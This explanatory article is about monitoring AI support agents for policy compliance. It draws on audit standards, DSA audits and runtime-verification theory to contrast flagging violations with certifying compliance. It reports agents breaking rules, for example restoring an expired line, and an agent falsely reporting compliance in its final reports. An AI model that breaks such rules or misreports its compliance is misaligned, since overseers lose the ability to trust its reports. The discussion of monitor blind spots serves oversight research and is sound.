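# Oversight that certifies compliance as well as flagging violations

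## Flagging violations and certifying compliance

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it look up records, send messages, change accounts or run programs. Organisations that deploy agents give them rules, and some use a monitor to check whether the agents follow them. The monitor can be a program, a model or a person that observes an agent's run. In violation-only monitoring, the simplest design, the monitor reports only violations. In two-sided monitoring, it reports for every rule whether the agent met it, the agent violated it, the rule did not apply, or there was too little evidence to tell. The designs differ in what an operator can conclude when the monitor reports no violations, in what they cost, and in the mistakes they can make.

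A telecom support agent will serve as the example throughout. It comes from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which one language model plays the support agent of a phone company and another plays the customer. Both have tools: the agent can change the account, while the customer can change settings on the phone. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, checked recorded runs of this agent against twenty rules drawn from the company's policy. Three of them are enough here:

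- The restoration rule: once the account record has shown that a line's contract has ended, the agent must never restore that line, even if the customer has paid every overdue bill.
- The diagnostic rule: after every repair to the customer's phone, the agent must see to it that a diagnostic follows. Repairs change something, such as the seating of the SIM card; diagnostics, such as a speed test, only read.
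- The top-up rule: before selling extra data, the agent must check how much data the line has used.

The monitor works from a trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. In one trace that Huang examined, the agent looks up a suspended line and reads that the line's contract ended on 31 January 2025, almost four weeks before the date on the benchmark's clock. The agent helps the customer pay an overdue bill, restores the line, and transfers the customer to a human colleague. The benchmark scored the run as a success because its test for that task required only the transfer. A monitor that checks the whole trace against the restoration rule flags the restoration.

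### What silence can mean

In an invented run under the same policy, a customer complains that mobile data has stopped working. The agent finds the account, which has three lines and, according to its record, a contract that runs until the end of 2026. The agent reads a usage record, sees that the month's allowance has run out, and sells one gigabyte. The connection is still slow, so the agent asks the customer to switch off Data Saver mode on the phone. The conversation ends after the customer writes that everything works now, and the monitor raises no flag.

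The silence on the top-up rule may mean that the agent followed it, since the trace shows a usage reading before the sale.

The restoration rule differs because it never applied. Huang writes each policy rule as an implication, G ∀x (ρ(x) ⇒ χ(x)), which means that at every point in the trace, and for every line x, if the situation ρ has arisen, then the requirement χ holds. The rule applies to a run only if ρ arises somewhere in it, which the formula does not require. An implication with a false condition is true, so a run in which no record shows an ended contract satisfies the restoration rule, whatever the agent would have done with such a record.

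Engineers who verify hardware designs call this vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the textbook example of a rule that an acknowledgment must follow every request, which holds in any system that never produces a request. The paper cites industrial experience that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. With a support agent, a vacuous pass on a single call is less worrying, since it is normal for a call not to involve an expired contract, but a rule that applies in no run at all deserves suspicion. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) reports that 12 of 113 hand-written access restrictions covered no possible request. One of them restricted "registered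 private receivers" in a system whose sixteen private receivers were all unregistered. All twelve passed the soundness check, because a restriction that blocks nothing cannot block anything wrongly. The paper's remedy is a second check that every restriction covers at least one request.

The monitor may lack the information to check compliance with the diagnostic rule. The customer made the repair on their phone and would have run a speed test there too. In τ²-Bench, the agent sees the customer's ordinary replies but not the messages in which the customer operates the phone. A monitor with the same view sees the customer's report that everything works now, but cannot tell whether the customer ran a test or only glanced at the screen.

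Gaps of this kind take several forms. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, show that if a record omits even one field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from that record whether the rule was followed, however many other events it contains. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, give an example in which the agent's own trace lists one script that finished without error, while the operating system's record shows that the script opened a private key and connected to an outside server. The relevant fact can also lie outside the agent's run. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines actions that the user wanted and that seemed appropriate from the model's context, but broke company policy because of facts missing from that context. Five models committed such violations in 90 to 98% of the risky test cases, and a monitor with access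 only to the same context would have no basis for flagging them. The restoration rule has a similar gap. As Huang points out, "no restoration after the record has shown an ended contract" and "no restoration of a line whose contract has actually ended" are equivalent only if the records are available and up to date.

Finally, the monitor may have made a mistake. The account in the invented run has three lines, so the agent could read the usage of line L1001 and then sell the gigabyte to line L1002. A monitor that tests only whether some usage reading came before the sale would flag nothing, although the agent broke the rule. Cruder mistakes occur in practice. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a checker that counted violations in the files it had read and reported a pass when the count was zero. Given one file of a type that it skipped, it read nothing, found no violations and reported a pass,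 with the same output code as after a complete scan. Its developer discovered the fault only by running it.

The monitor's report is empty in all four situations, but they call for different responses from the operator. The operator doesn't need to act if the agent met the rule, but needs to improve the record if the monitor could not see a diagnostic, and to correct the test for the usage reading.

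### Obligations and prohibitions

The restoration rule is a prohibition, which an agent breaks by doing something, and the diagnostic rule is an obligation, which an agent breaks by failing to do something. Bühler and colleagues build their monitoring system around this division and observe that the two kinds of violation come to light at different times. A single event is enough to report a forbidden act as soon as it happens. A failure to act is certain only once the run has ended, because until then the agent could still do what was required. Neither check can replace the other, because an agent that ignores its developers' guidance may break no prohibition, while an agent that follows instructions planted by an attacker can leak a key and still meet the obligation to follow guidance.

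A system that refuses every useful task satisfies a set of rules made up only of prohibitions. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, expresses this known weakness with sets of behaviours: L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max, where L_min contains what a system must be able to do, L_system what it can do, and L_max what it may do. If the specification contains only the upper limit, L_max, nothing requires the system to do anything useful. Adding the diagnostic rule does not fully fix this in the telecom case, because an agent that never attempts a repair is never required to run a diagnostic. Such an agent would show up in a report of whether the rule applied, but not in a list of violations.

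Omissions are also common. *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark of how well tool-using agents follow written procedures, tested six models in six domains, with five attempts at each test case. Of all failed checks, 58% were for required calls that the agent never made and 20% were for forbidden calls. These proportions depend on how many checks of each type the benchmark contains, so they do not apply directly to a deployed agent. But missing calls were the largest group of failures in every domain and for every model, and a monitor that checks only for forbidden acts would miss all of them.

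Prohibitions and obligations need opposite kinds of evidence. One restoration after an ended-contract record proves that the agent broke the restoration rule, whatever else is missing from the trace. To prove that the agent kept the rule, the monitor needs a trace that would have contained any such restoration. For the diagnostic rule the burden is reversed: one speed test after a repair proves that the agent met the rule for that repair, while proof of a breach requires a trace that would have contained the test. (To confirm the rule for the whole run, the monitor must also have seen every repair.)

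*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A firm allows its agent to email attachments to outsiders only if a person has approved a permission beforehand. For one email, the permission server's log is complete and contains no such permission, so the agent violated the policy. For another, the log also shows no permission, but the firm lost that hour of the log in a storage migration. Reporting a violation there would be an error, because the permission may have existed. A monitor that flags every missing diagnostic makes the same error whenever the customer ran a test that the trace did not capture.

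The top-up rule lies between the two types. It obliges the agent to do something by the time of a sale, so a breach is certain at the sale rather than at the end of the run. This makes the rule suitable for a gate, which can refuse an action before the system executes it. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes such a monitor, which sits between the agent and its tools and keeps one trace of the events it let through and another of everything it observed, including the calls it blocked. For the telecom agent, a gate could refuse a sale until it has recorded a usage reading for the line, and refuse a restoration once it has recorded an ended contract. Huang notes that every relevant call must pass through the gate and that the account must not change between the check and the action. A gate cannot enforce the diagnostic rule, because refusing calls does not cause a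 speed test to run.

### Verdicts and errors

A certificate states that the agent met a named rule in a named scope, and gives the evidence. For the invented run, it might read "top-up rule, this run, line L1002, usage reading at step 12, sale at step 15." It covers only the rule as written. In another of Huang's traces, the agent reads twice that a customer has used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, tells the customer that plenty is left, and then sells them a gigabyte for two dollars. The agent checked usage before the sale, so a certificate for the top-up rule would be correct, even though the sale made no sense.

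When the evidence supports neither a flag nor a certificate, the verdict is unresolved. Software that checks computers against security rules already makes similar distinctions. The US standards institute NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2* provides separate results for a rule that passed, failed, did not apply or went unchecked, and for a check that could not finish, for instance because the tool lacked access rights. *Operational Identity* (2026), a paper on auditing whether systems follow the rules they declare, says unresolved cases should be kept apart from passes because privacy, security and trade secrets often prevent an audit from reaching a verdict, and grouping the two together would "let an unexaminable system present as a conformant one".

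The table sets the possible reports about an applicable rule against what the agent did.

| Report | The agent complied | The agent violated the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | False accusation | Correct flag |
| Certificate | Correct certificate | False certificate |
| Unresolved | Compliance not confirmed | Missed violation, with the gap on record |
| Silence (violation-only monitoring) | Compliance not confirmed | Missed violation, with no sign of it |

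A false accusation is a flag against an agent that complied. A missed violation is any violation that raised no flag, including one that the monitor wrongly set aside as not applicable. A false certificate is a certificate for a rule that the agent violated. It is also a missed violation, but it adds an assertion of compliance that somebody may rely on.

Monitoring only for violations takes less work than certifying compliance. A monitor watching for forbidden restorations needs to recognise only one pattern of events, and nobody has to show that the trace is complete. It also involves a weaker claim. Huang, for example, expressly declines to count runs without a flag as evidence of compliance, and auditors are similarly careful when they state only that they found nothing wrong. However, readers may still take an empty report as evidence of compliance.

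Two-sided monitoring requires more complete records and more work from the people who keep them. Part of that work is already done for the diagnostic rule, because a monitor that looks for missing diagnostics has to find the ones that took place. For the restoration rule, the operator must establish that the trace would have recorded any restoration. In return, the report shows omissions and blind spots and, as Zhao recommends, can identify the record that would have settled an unresolved verdict. The operator of the telecom agent, for example, would learn that the phone's own log is missing.

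Certifying compliance creates a risk of false certificates, which are easy to produce. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents break workplace rules when they persist at a task, and examines their final reports after violations. Gemma 4 26B reported compliance in 12 of 20 such runs, though two other models never did. A monitor that accepted those reports as evidence would have certified the 12 runs as compliant. False certificates are possible even when the agent is honest. In the invented run, the monitor that accepts any usage reading would certify that the top-up rule was met, citing the reading of line L1001 for a sale to line L1002. A reviewer who compares the two line numbers can find the mistake, which was not possible with the empty report, but one who looks only at the word "met" will close the case.

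## How auditors state positive and negative conclusions

Auditors distinguish between reporting that an organisation complied with a rule and reporting that they found no sign of a breach. Their professional standards set out how much extra work the positive statement requires and what auditors must do when the evidence supports neither.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers auditors who check something other than past financial results, such as whether a company has complied with a law. It provides for two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor makes the risk of wrongly giving a clean report acceptably low and words the opinion positively: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." For limited assurance, the auditor accepts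 a higher risk and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material breach. A breach is material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the report.

The positive opinion takes more work at each stage. Much of that work concerns internal controls, the measures an organisation uses to prevent or catch its own errors.

| Stage | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
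|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify the areas where a material error is likely | Identify the risks of material error and assess them |
| Controls | Consider how the organisation prepared its information | Evaluate the design of the relevant controls, and confirm by more than asking staff that they are in place |
| Testing | Examine the likely areas, often with fewer items and more reliance on staff's answers | Respond to each assessed risk, and test whether controls worked if the opinion relies on them or other evidence would not be enough |
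| Unexpected evidence | Do more work if something suggests a material error | Revise the risk assessment and the planned work if new evidence contradicts the old |

Suppose the phone company wants assurance that its support agent followed the top-up rule throughout November. For limited assurance, an auditor might ask staff how the usage check works, compare the number of usage readings that month with the number of sales, and follow up on anything odd. For a positive opinion, the auditor would have to find out what makes the agent read the usage before a sale and confirm that this mechanism is in place. If the auditor relies on the mechanism, they must also test whether it worked during the month.

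Limited assurance ranges from slightly more than a trivial gain in confidence to just short of reasonable assurance. Because the conclusion is worded the same way across this range, the auditor must summarise the procedures and state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. ISAE 3000 also suggests mentioning usual procedures that the auditor left out. Auditors may report with a symbol, such as a seal on a website, only if a written report is readily available with it. A monitor's empty list of flags comes with no summary of procedures, so its reader cannot tell how much the monitor checked.

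An auditor also cannot give the limited conclusion merely because nothing suspicious turned up. Under IAASB guidance, if the procedures produced too little evidence, the auditor must consider extending the work or trying another procedure, even with no reason to suspect an error. If neither is practicable, the auditor must qualify the conclusion, disclaim it, or withdraw from the engagement where the law allows.

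A qualified conclusion excludes the affected matter with the words "except for". When evidence is missing, a qualified conclusion is appropriate if the possible effects are material but not pervasive, which roughly means confined to a limited part of the subject. If the possible effects are both material and pervasive, the auditor disclaims, stating that the evidence is insufficient and that the report expresses no conclusion. When the auditor has established a breach, the conclusion is qualified or, if the breach is pervasive, adverse, meaning that the entity did not comply.

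If the phone company had lost the agent's traces for one afternoon in November, the auditor might give a positive opinion except for that afternoon. If the company kept no record of what happens on customers' phones, the auditor would probably have to disclaim a conclusion on the diagnostic rule. If the auditor knows of a breach and is also missing evidence, the report must describe both.

### A compliance audit step by step

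Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) has a standard specifically for compliance, *ASAE 3100 Compliance Engagements*, which has no international equivalent. The invented November audit can illustrate the standard's steps.

The auditor begins with the criteria, the benchmarks for judging compliance. Guidance from the AUASB on a companion standard lists five properties of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. Criteria are reliable if different auditors applying them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable. The rule "Check how much data the line has used before selling more" is nearly specific enough, but the company and the auditor would still have to agree whether a reading from the previous day counts. The auditor must also consider whether the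 activity under examination really determines compliance, as taking a usage reading does for this rule and training support staff would not.

Auditors address applicability when they set the scope. The written terms specify the requirements and the period, and for a positive opinion the auditor also considers how often the relevant activity occurs. For the top-up rule, the population is every sale of extra data in November. Calls without a sale are excluded, so even thousands of them cannot raise the compliance rate. For the restoration rule, the population would be the lines whose contracts had ended, and if there were none, there would be nothing to test.

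The company must also agree to give the auditor all relevant records and unrestricted access to the staff who may have evidence. The auditor then tests whether the usage check worked. Under ASAE 3100, an auditor giving limited assurance may examine the results of exception reports and monitoring instead of testing the activity directly. For reasonable assurance, those results may reduce direct testing but cannot eliminate it. The phone company's list of flags is an exception report, so it could support a statement that nothing had come to the auditor's attention. For a positive opinion, the auditor would also have to examine some of the sales.

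If the auditor draws a sample, every sale must have a chance of selection, and the sample must represent the whole month. If the auditor can't test a selected sale by the planned procedure or a suitable alternative, that sale counts as a deviation. The auditor counts it this way to keep lost records from improving the result, not to accuse the agent of mishandling the sale. The rule is therefore consistent with Zhao's example of the lost hour of a permission log, where reporting a violation would be an error. A two-sided monitor can do the same by leaving the verdict on an individual run unresolved while counting that run against any claim about the month.

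Some sampled sales may have no usage reading. The auditor considers whether these exceptions are isolated or systematic, how large they are, and what they cost the company. If the exceptions lead the auditor to suspect a material breach, the auditor investigates further, even for limited assurance. The auditor tells management about every breach that is not clearly trivial. Before concluding, the auditor also obtains a written statement from management that it has disclosed the breaches it knows about.

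The auditor's conclusion follows the scheme of ISAE 3000 and is positive, qualified, adverse or disclaimed. An auditor can give a positive conclusion despite finding exceptions, provided that the exceptions, taken together, are not material.

### Incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection

A sample can mislead an auditor in two ways. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, defines both in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. Incorrect acceptance occurs when the sample supports the conclusion that an account is not materially misstated, but it is. Incorrect rejection occurs when the sample indicates a material misstatement where there is none. The standard makes a parallel distinction for tests of controls, where a sample can make a control look more or less effective than it is. In the terms used for monitors,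 incorrect acceptance corresponds to a false certificate and incorrect rejection to a false accusation.

Auditors usually guard more against incorrect acceptance because they are less likely to discover that error than an incorrect rejection. After an incorrect rejection, the auditor does more work, which makes the audit more expensive but would ordinarily lead to the right conclusion. After an incorrect acceptance, the auditor has no reason to look again, so the misstatement stays in the accounts.

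The planning rules reflect this difference. When auditors plan a sample, they must decide how much risk of incorrect acceptance they will allow, but the list of planning factors does not include the risk of incorrect rejection. ISAE 3000 similarly defines engagement risk only as the risk of an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated.

This reasoning applies to a monitor only if somebody investigates its flags. When a flag automatically blocks a sale or shuts down an agent, nobody does the additional work that would correct a false accusation. An operator who copies the auditors' priorities without doing this additional work would leave those mistakes uncorrected.

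PCAOB guidance also covers auditors' errors that are unrelated to sampling. An auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a misstatement, either by choosing an unsuitable procedure or by failing to recognise an error in a document. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts they owe according to a company's books will not reveal unrecorded debts. To find omissions, the auditor has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents when looking for unrecorded sales.

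The same applies to obligations that an agent can break by omission. Someone who samples recorded speed tests will never find a repair that lacked one. The sample has to come from the repairs, preferably from the phone's own log, because the agent's trace may not include every repair.

### Verdicts on each obligation under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from the research project DSA Observatory, explains that Article 37 requires these companies to commission an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), require a separate conclusion on each audited obligation, with reasonable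 assurance, so an auditor cannot simply report that nothing suspicious turned up.

Each conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Comments may suggest better controls or benchmarks, but may not cast doubt on compliance. If a company broke an obligation during only part of the year, the report should make that clear alongside the negative conclusion. Auditors have to assess the company's internal controls and look for direct evidence of compliance. For algorithmic systems, they should include tests, for instance in simulated environments. They may work from samples if they justify the sample size and sampling method.

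Many obligations do not apply to a given service. In the first round of audits, published in 2024, the accounting firm Deloitte counted an average of 109 out-of-scope obligations per service. Counting these as compliance would have made the results look considerably better without any change in what the services did.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from the second round. Of the conclusions on individual obligations, 79% were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative, compared with 72%, 17% and 11% a year earlier. But the overall opinion was negative for 19 of the 23 services, positive for one and positive with comments for another. The remaining two services received no overall opinion.

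Most services therefore failed overall even though auditors found relatively few breaches. The separate conclusions help to locate those breaches. In 43% of the reports, for example, the auditor gave a negative conclusion on Article 16(5), which requires services to notify people promptly of decisions and of their options for redress. Negative conclusions can differ in severity. The audit report that Google (2025) published for its Play store separates partial compliance from non-compliance and marks the cases of partial compliance that the company has since remedied, but all of these count as negative.

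Auditors could not reach a conclusion on some obligations. KPMG's three percentages add up to 100, so they appear to leave these cases out. The share of these obligations was highest for the retailer Zalando, where auditors cited insufficient evidence, and for Facebook and Instagram, mainly because of ongoing Commission investigations. Auditors did not treat such investigations consistently. X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any obligation but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. An operator who combines a monitor's verdicts into one result needs a fixed rule for the unresolved ones, or similar evidence will produce different results.

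A positive conclusion may also establish less than it seems to. Articles 34 and 35 require companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. According to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), most first-round conclusions on these articles were positive or positive with comments. The auditors had checked whether companies documented a risk assessment, linked the risks to countermeasures and had the right internal policies. These checks can show that a process existed, but they provide little evidence that it reduced the risks. The criteria also vary, because auditors base them on the companies' own benchmarks, and Deloitte found that companies interpreted the terms differently. Two services with positive conclusions on the same obligation may therefore have met different standards.

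*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the third round of reports, which companies published in late 2026, as lengthy and often hard to understand. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026. A company's first audit period starts four months after it receives notice, and the auditor must finish the report within a year after that, so the first audit report on ChatGPT should be complete by about December 2027.

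The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers. The law, SB 315, requires them from 2028. The value of a clean report will depend on its level of assurance and on whether the auditor reaches a conclusion about the developer's conduct or only about its documents.

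### Differences between an auditor and a monitor

People trust an audit opinion partly because of who gives it. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor must be independent, belong to a firm with quality controls, and sign the report. An auditor who gives a wrong opinion can face litigation and bad publicity. The auditor can question managers and, under the DSA, inspect a company's systems and use its test environments. An annual audit also gives the auditor time to investigate odd results.

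A monitor that checks every run of the telecom agent usually has only the trace as evidence and must reach a verdict quickly. It cannot phone the customer to ask about a speed test. If it issues a false certificate, the operator and the customer bear the consequences.

These differences matter less for narrow rules. Establishing that a usage reading for line L1002 came before a sale to that line does not require interviewing a manager. The monitor can also check every sale, which removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample. The other errors that AS 2315 describes remain, and automation can multiply them. A monitor that accepts a reading from any line will make the same mistake every time the reading comes from the wrong line, whereas an auditor who confuses two lines once may notice on the next sale.

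Certificates for individual runs are also stricter than an audit opinion. An opinion of compliance "in all material respects" allows for a few minor breaches in a month of sales, whereas a full set of certificates for November would mean that the agent made no unchecked sales. The monitor would have to meet this stricter standard with fewer ways than an auditor has to investigate a doubtful case.

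The monitor is therefore more useful as one of the operator's controls than as a replacement for the auditor. A person with access to the company's systems can establish whether the traces are complete, try the monitor on runs with known violations, and examine a sample of certified runs directly. The monitor can then apply the tested check to every run. The person's work has to be repeated when the agent, its tools or its logs change because, as the IAASB points out, an auditor's conclusion about a process covers only the period examined, not how the process will work in the future.

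## Which obligations a monitor can confirm

Even a monitor with a complete trace and no faults cannot certify every rule at every moment. While the telecom agent is still talking to a customer, it could restore a line whose contract has ended, so it would be premature to certify that the agent has complied with the restoration rule. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks single executions of a system against a rule, has established which verdicts are possible for which rules, and when. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, point out that the method works on black boxes because it needs only the events a system produces, not a model of the system. That makes it suitable for agents built on language models.

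### Soundness and completeness

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) treats a rule as the set P of all traces that comply with it. A trace is the sequence of events in a run, finite if the run stops and infinite otherwise. A monitor reads the events in order and may accept the trace, which certifies compliance, or reject it, which flags a violation. It must reach any verdict after finitely many events and cannot revoke it, so a monitor that accepts a finite trace s also accepts every trace that begins with s. The same holds for rejection.

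Three properties describe how well a monitor does its job:

- A sound monitor accepts only traces in P and rejects only traces outside P, so it issues no false certificates and makes no false accusations.
- A satisfaction-complete monitor accepts every trace in P, so every compliant run gets a certificate.
- A violation-complete monitor rejects every trace outside P, so it misses no violations.

Aceto and colleagues prove that a monitor can be sound, satisfaction-complete and violation-complete only for trivial rules, which either every trace satisfies or no trace does. The proof looks at the empty trace ε, in which nothing has happened yet. If ε complies with the rule, a satisfaction-complete monitor must accept it. Every trace begins with ε and the verdict is irrevocable, so the monitor accepts every trace, and because it is sound, every trace must comply. If ε breaks the rule, a violation-complete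 monitor must reject ε, and therefore every trace, so no trace complies.

A run in which nothing happens breaks no prohibition, including the restoration rule, so a complete monitor would have to certify compliance before the first event. The certificate would still stand ten minutes later, when the agent broke the rule by restoring an expired line.

The proof works because the monitor does not know whether the run has stopped. The empty trace is a complete run if the conversation never starts, and it is also the beginning of every other run. If runs never stop, the result no longer holds for some non-trivial rules, as Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues show in *Adventures in Monitorability* (2019). For example, a monitor can always give a verdict on a rule about the first two events once both have happened. For other rules, designers have to give up either soundness or completeness. Aceto and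 colleagues regard soundness as non-negotiable, so they give up completeness.

### Four rules, event by event

An invented call shows which kind of completeness each rule allows. Suppose the account record shows that the contract has ended, and the operator has added the phone's log to the trace so the monitor can see repairs and diagnostics. In the formulas below, G means "always" and F means "now or at some later point".

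- No restoration: the agent never restores the line, G ¬restore.
- One diagnostic: a diagnostic takes place at some point, F diagnostic.
- Diagnostic after every repair: G (repair → F diagnostic).
- Diagnostic within five minutes of every repair: G (repair → F≤5 diagnostic).

The table gives the verdict a sound monitor can reach at each point. "Open" means the monitor can neither certify compliance with the rule nor flag a violation.

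| Time | Event | No restoration | One diagnostic | Diagnostic after every repair | Diagnostic within five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent reads the record | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| 10:02 | Repair | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| 10:04 | Speed test | Open | Met | Open | Open |
| 10:06 | Another repair | Open | Met | Open | Open |
| 10:11 | Deadline passes | Open | Met | Open | Violated |
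| 10:13 | Speed test | Open | Met | Open | Violated |
| 10:15 | Agent restores the line | Violated | Met | Open | Violated |
| 10:16 | Call ends | Violated | Met | Met | Violated |

"No restoration" is a safety property, which means that every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant. In this trace, that beginning ends with the restoration at 10:15. Before that, the monitor cannot certify compliance, because any trace without a restoration could still continue with one.

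"One diagnostic" is a co-safety property, meaning that every trace that satisfies it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo this. The speed test at 10:04 satisfies it. Before then, the monitor could not have flagged a missing test, however long the customer waited, because a test could still have come.

Aceto and colleagues prove that a sound monitor can catch every violation exactly when the rule is a safety property, and every satisfaction exactly when it is a co-safety property. A sound monitor may reject a finite trace only if all its continuations violate the rule. It can never reject a violating trace that has no such beginning, but if every violating trace has one, as a safety property requires, it can catch them all by rejecting at that point. The argument for satisfaction is the same with the verdicts exchanged.

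"Diagnostic after every repair" is neither a safety nor a co-safety property. A monitor cannot certify compliance during the run because another repair could always follow without a diagnostic, and it cannot flag a violation because a diagnostic could still follow the last repair. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly when no continuation, however long, can bring the monitor to a verdict. For this rule even the empty trace is ugly, so the monitor cannot reach a verdict at any point while the run continues.

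With a deadline, the monitor can reach a verdict on each repair. It can certify the 10:02 repair at 10:04 and flag the 10:06 repair at 10:11. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can catch every violation of such a rule but cannot certify the rule as a whole, because another repair may come. A monitor can do both if the rule also limits the period in which requests count. In one of the paper's examples, the rule covers only requests between time 1 and time 3. Each request needs an answer two to five time units later, so the monitor reaches its final verdict at most five units after the last request. If the phone company's rule covered only repairs in the first 30 minutes of a call, a monitor could certify it after 35 minutes even if the call went on.

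A monitor needs a clock to check deadlines. Amara and colleagues assume in their results that time always moves on, which excludes sequences of events at times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on that never reach time 1. In an actual deployment, the more ordinary problem is late detection. A monitor that runs only when a new event arrives would not detect the missed 10:11 deadline until 10:13.

Adding a deadline also changes the rule. In the invented call, the agent satisfied the original diagnostic rule but broke the version with a five-minute deadline. If the monitor's designer adds a deadline only to get earlier verdicts, the monitor will flag agents that followed the policy as written. Whoever is responsible for the policy should decide whether to add one.

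Splitting a rule in two can let a monitor certify compliance with part of it. Aceto and colleagues discuss the rule that a failure never occurs and a success eventually does. Its telecom counterpart would be "never restore the line, and run a diagnostic at some point". If this is a single rule, the monitor can flag a restoration, but during the call it can neither flag a missing diagnostic nor certify anything. Once the rule is split, the monitor can certify the diagnostic at 10:04.

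### What the end of a run settles

When the call ends, the monitor can settle the verdicts it had left open, provided that it can observe the end. Aceto and colleagues note that every rule over finite traces is then monitorable. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing behavioural rules on AI agents' skills, also relies on traces being finite. Because a recorded trace is finite, a safety rule unfolds into a formula without quantifiers, which a solver can decide. At 10:16 in the invented call, the monitor can certify that a diagnostic followed every repair. If there had been no restoration, it could have certified that too.

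A monitor can therefore often flag a violation earlier than it can certify compliance. With a prohibition, it can flag the forbidden act when it happens, but it can certify compliance only at the end of the run. The order is reversed for a single obligation such as "one diagnostic", which the monitor can certify as soon as the diagnostic is done. But policies mostly apply to every line, every sale or every repair, and the monitor can't certify all cases until no further case can arise. An operator who wants earlier confirmation can ask for certificates on individual cases, such as one sale or repair, and leave the verdict on the whole run open.

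An agent that runs for months has no natural end, but the operator can choose a period, as an auditor does. A monitor can then give a final verdict on "no restoration of an expired line in November" on 1 December. The trace must also record the end as an explicit event. If the connection to the phone fails at 10:07, after a repair but before the diagnostic, the trace looks the same as if the customer had hung up. A monitor that treats every silence as the end would flag a violation even if the customer ran the diagnostic a minute later. The monitor should wait for an explicit closing event and leave the verdict open if none arrives.

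Some rules have no verdict at the end of a run because they concern what a program would do in other runs. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (Pinisetty, Antignac and colleagues, 2018) studies the requirement in European data protection law that an organisation collect no more personal data than it needs. In its example, a program takes a salary between $0 and $100,000 and grants a benefit if the salary is below $10,000. The program needs to know only which side of the limit the salary is on, so asking for the exact figure is excessive. The monitor looks for two different inputs with the same output. It has no verdict after the program grants the benefit for $5,000 and refuses it for $11,000, but it can flag a violation once the program also grants the benefit for $6,500.

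Watching the program in use generally cannot confirm that it collects only the minimum, because a pair of inputs that would reveal otherwise may never occur. If the set of possible inputs is finite and the program always returns the same output for the same input, a tester can get a definite answer by trying every input before deployment. A language-model agent talking with customers has far too many possible inputs to try, and it may respond differently to the same one.

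### Verdicts while the run continues

A monitor that must answer "true" or "false" at every moment will sometimes answer too early. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three values. For a rule φ in linear temporal logic, the language of G and F, and a finite trace u of a run that will go on, they define:

- [u ⊨ φ] = true if uσ satisfies φ for every infinite continuation σ
- [u ⊨ φ] = false if uσ satisfies φ for no infinite continuation σ
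- [u ⊨ φ] = inconclusive otherwise.

The definition requires a monitor to withhold a final verdict while some continuation could still contradict it (impartiality) and to give the verdict as soon as none can (anticipation). Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that turns any such formula into a machine that reads events and meets both requirements. In the worst case, the machine's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but their implementation builds part of the machine only as events arrive.

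Bauer and colleagues also object to an earlier kind of monitor that used a single "never violate" state both when the rule had been satisfied for good and when no verdict was possible any more. They consider it essential to keep these two situations apart. Neither can lead to a flag, so merging them does no harm to someone who wants only flags, but it removes the information that a certificate would need.

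The rule "diagnostic after every repair" stays inconclusive until the end of the call, so the three values give little information about it. *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, a later paper by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), divides the inconclusive verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false". If the three-valued definition gives a final verdict, the monitor keeps it. Otherwise, the monitor evaluates the rule as if the trace ended at that point. In the invented call, the rule becomes presumably false at the 10:02 repair, presumably true at the 10:04 speed test, presumably false again at 10:06 and presumably true again at 10:13.

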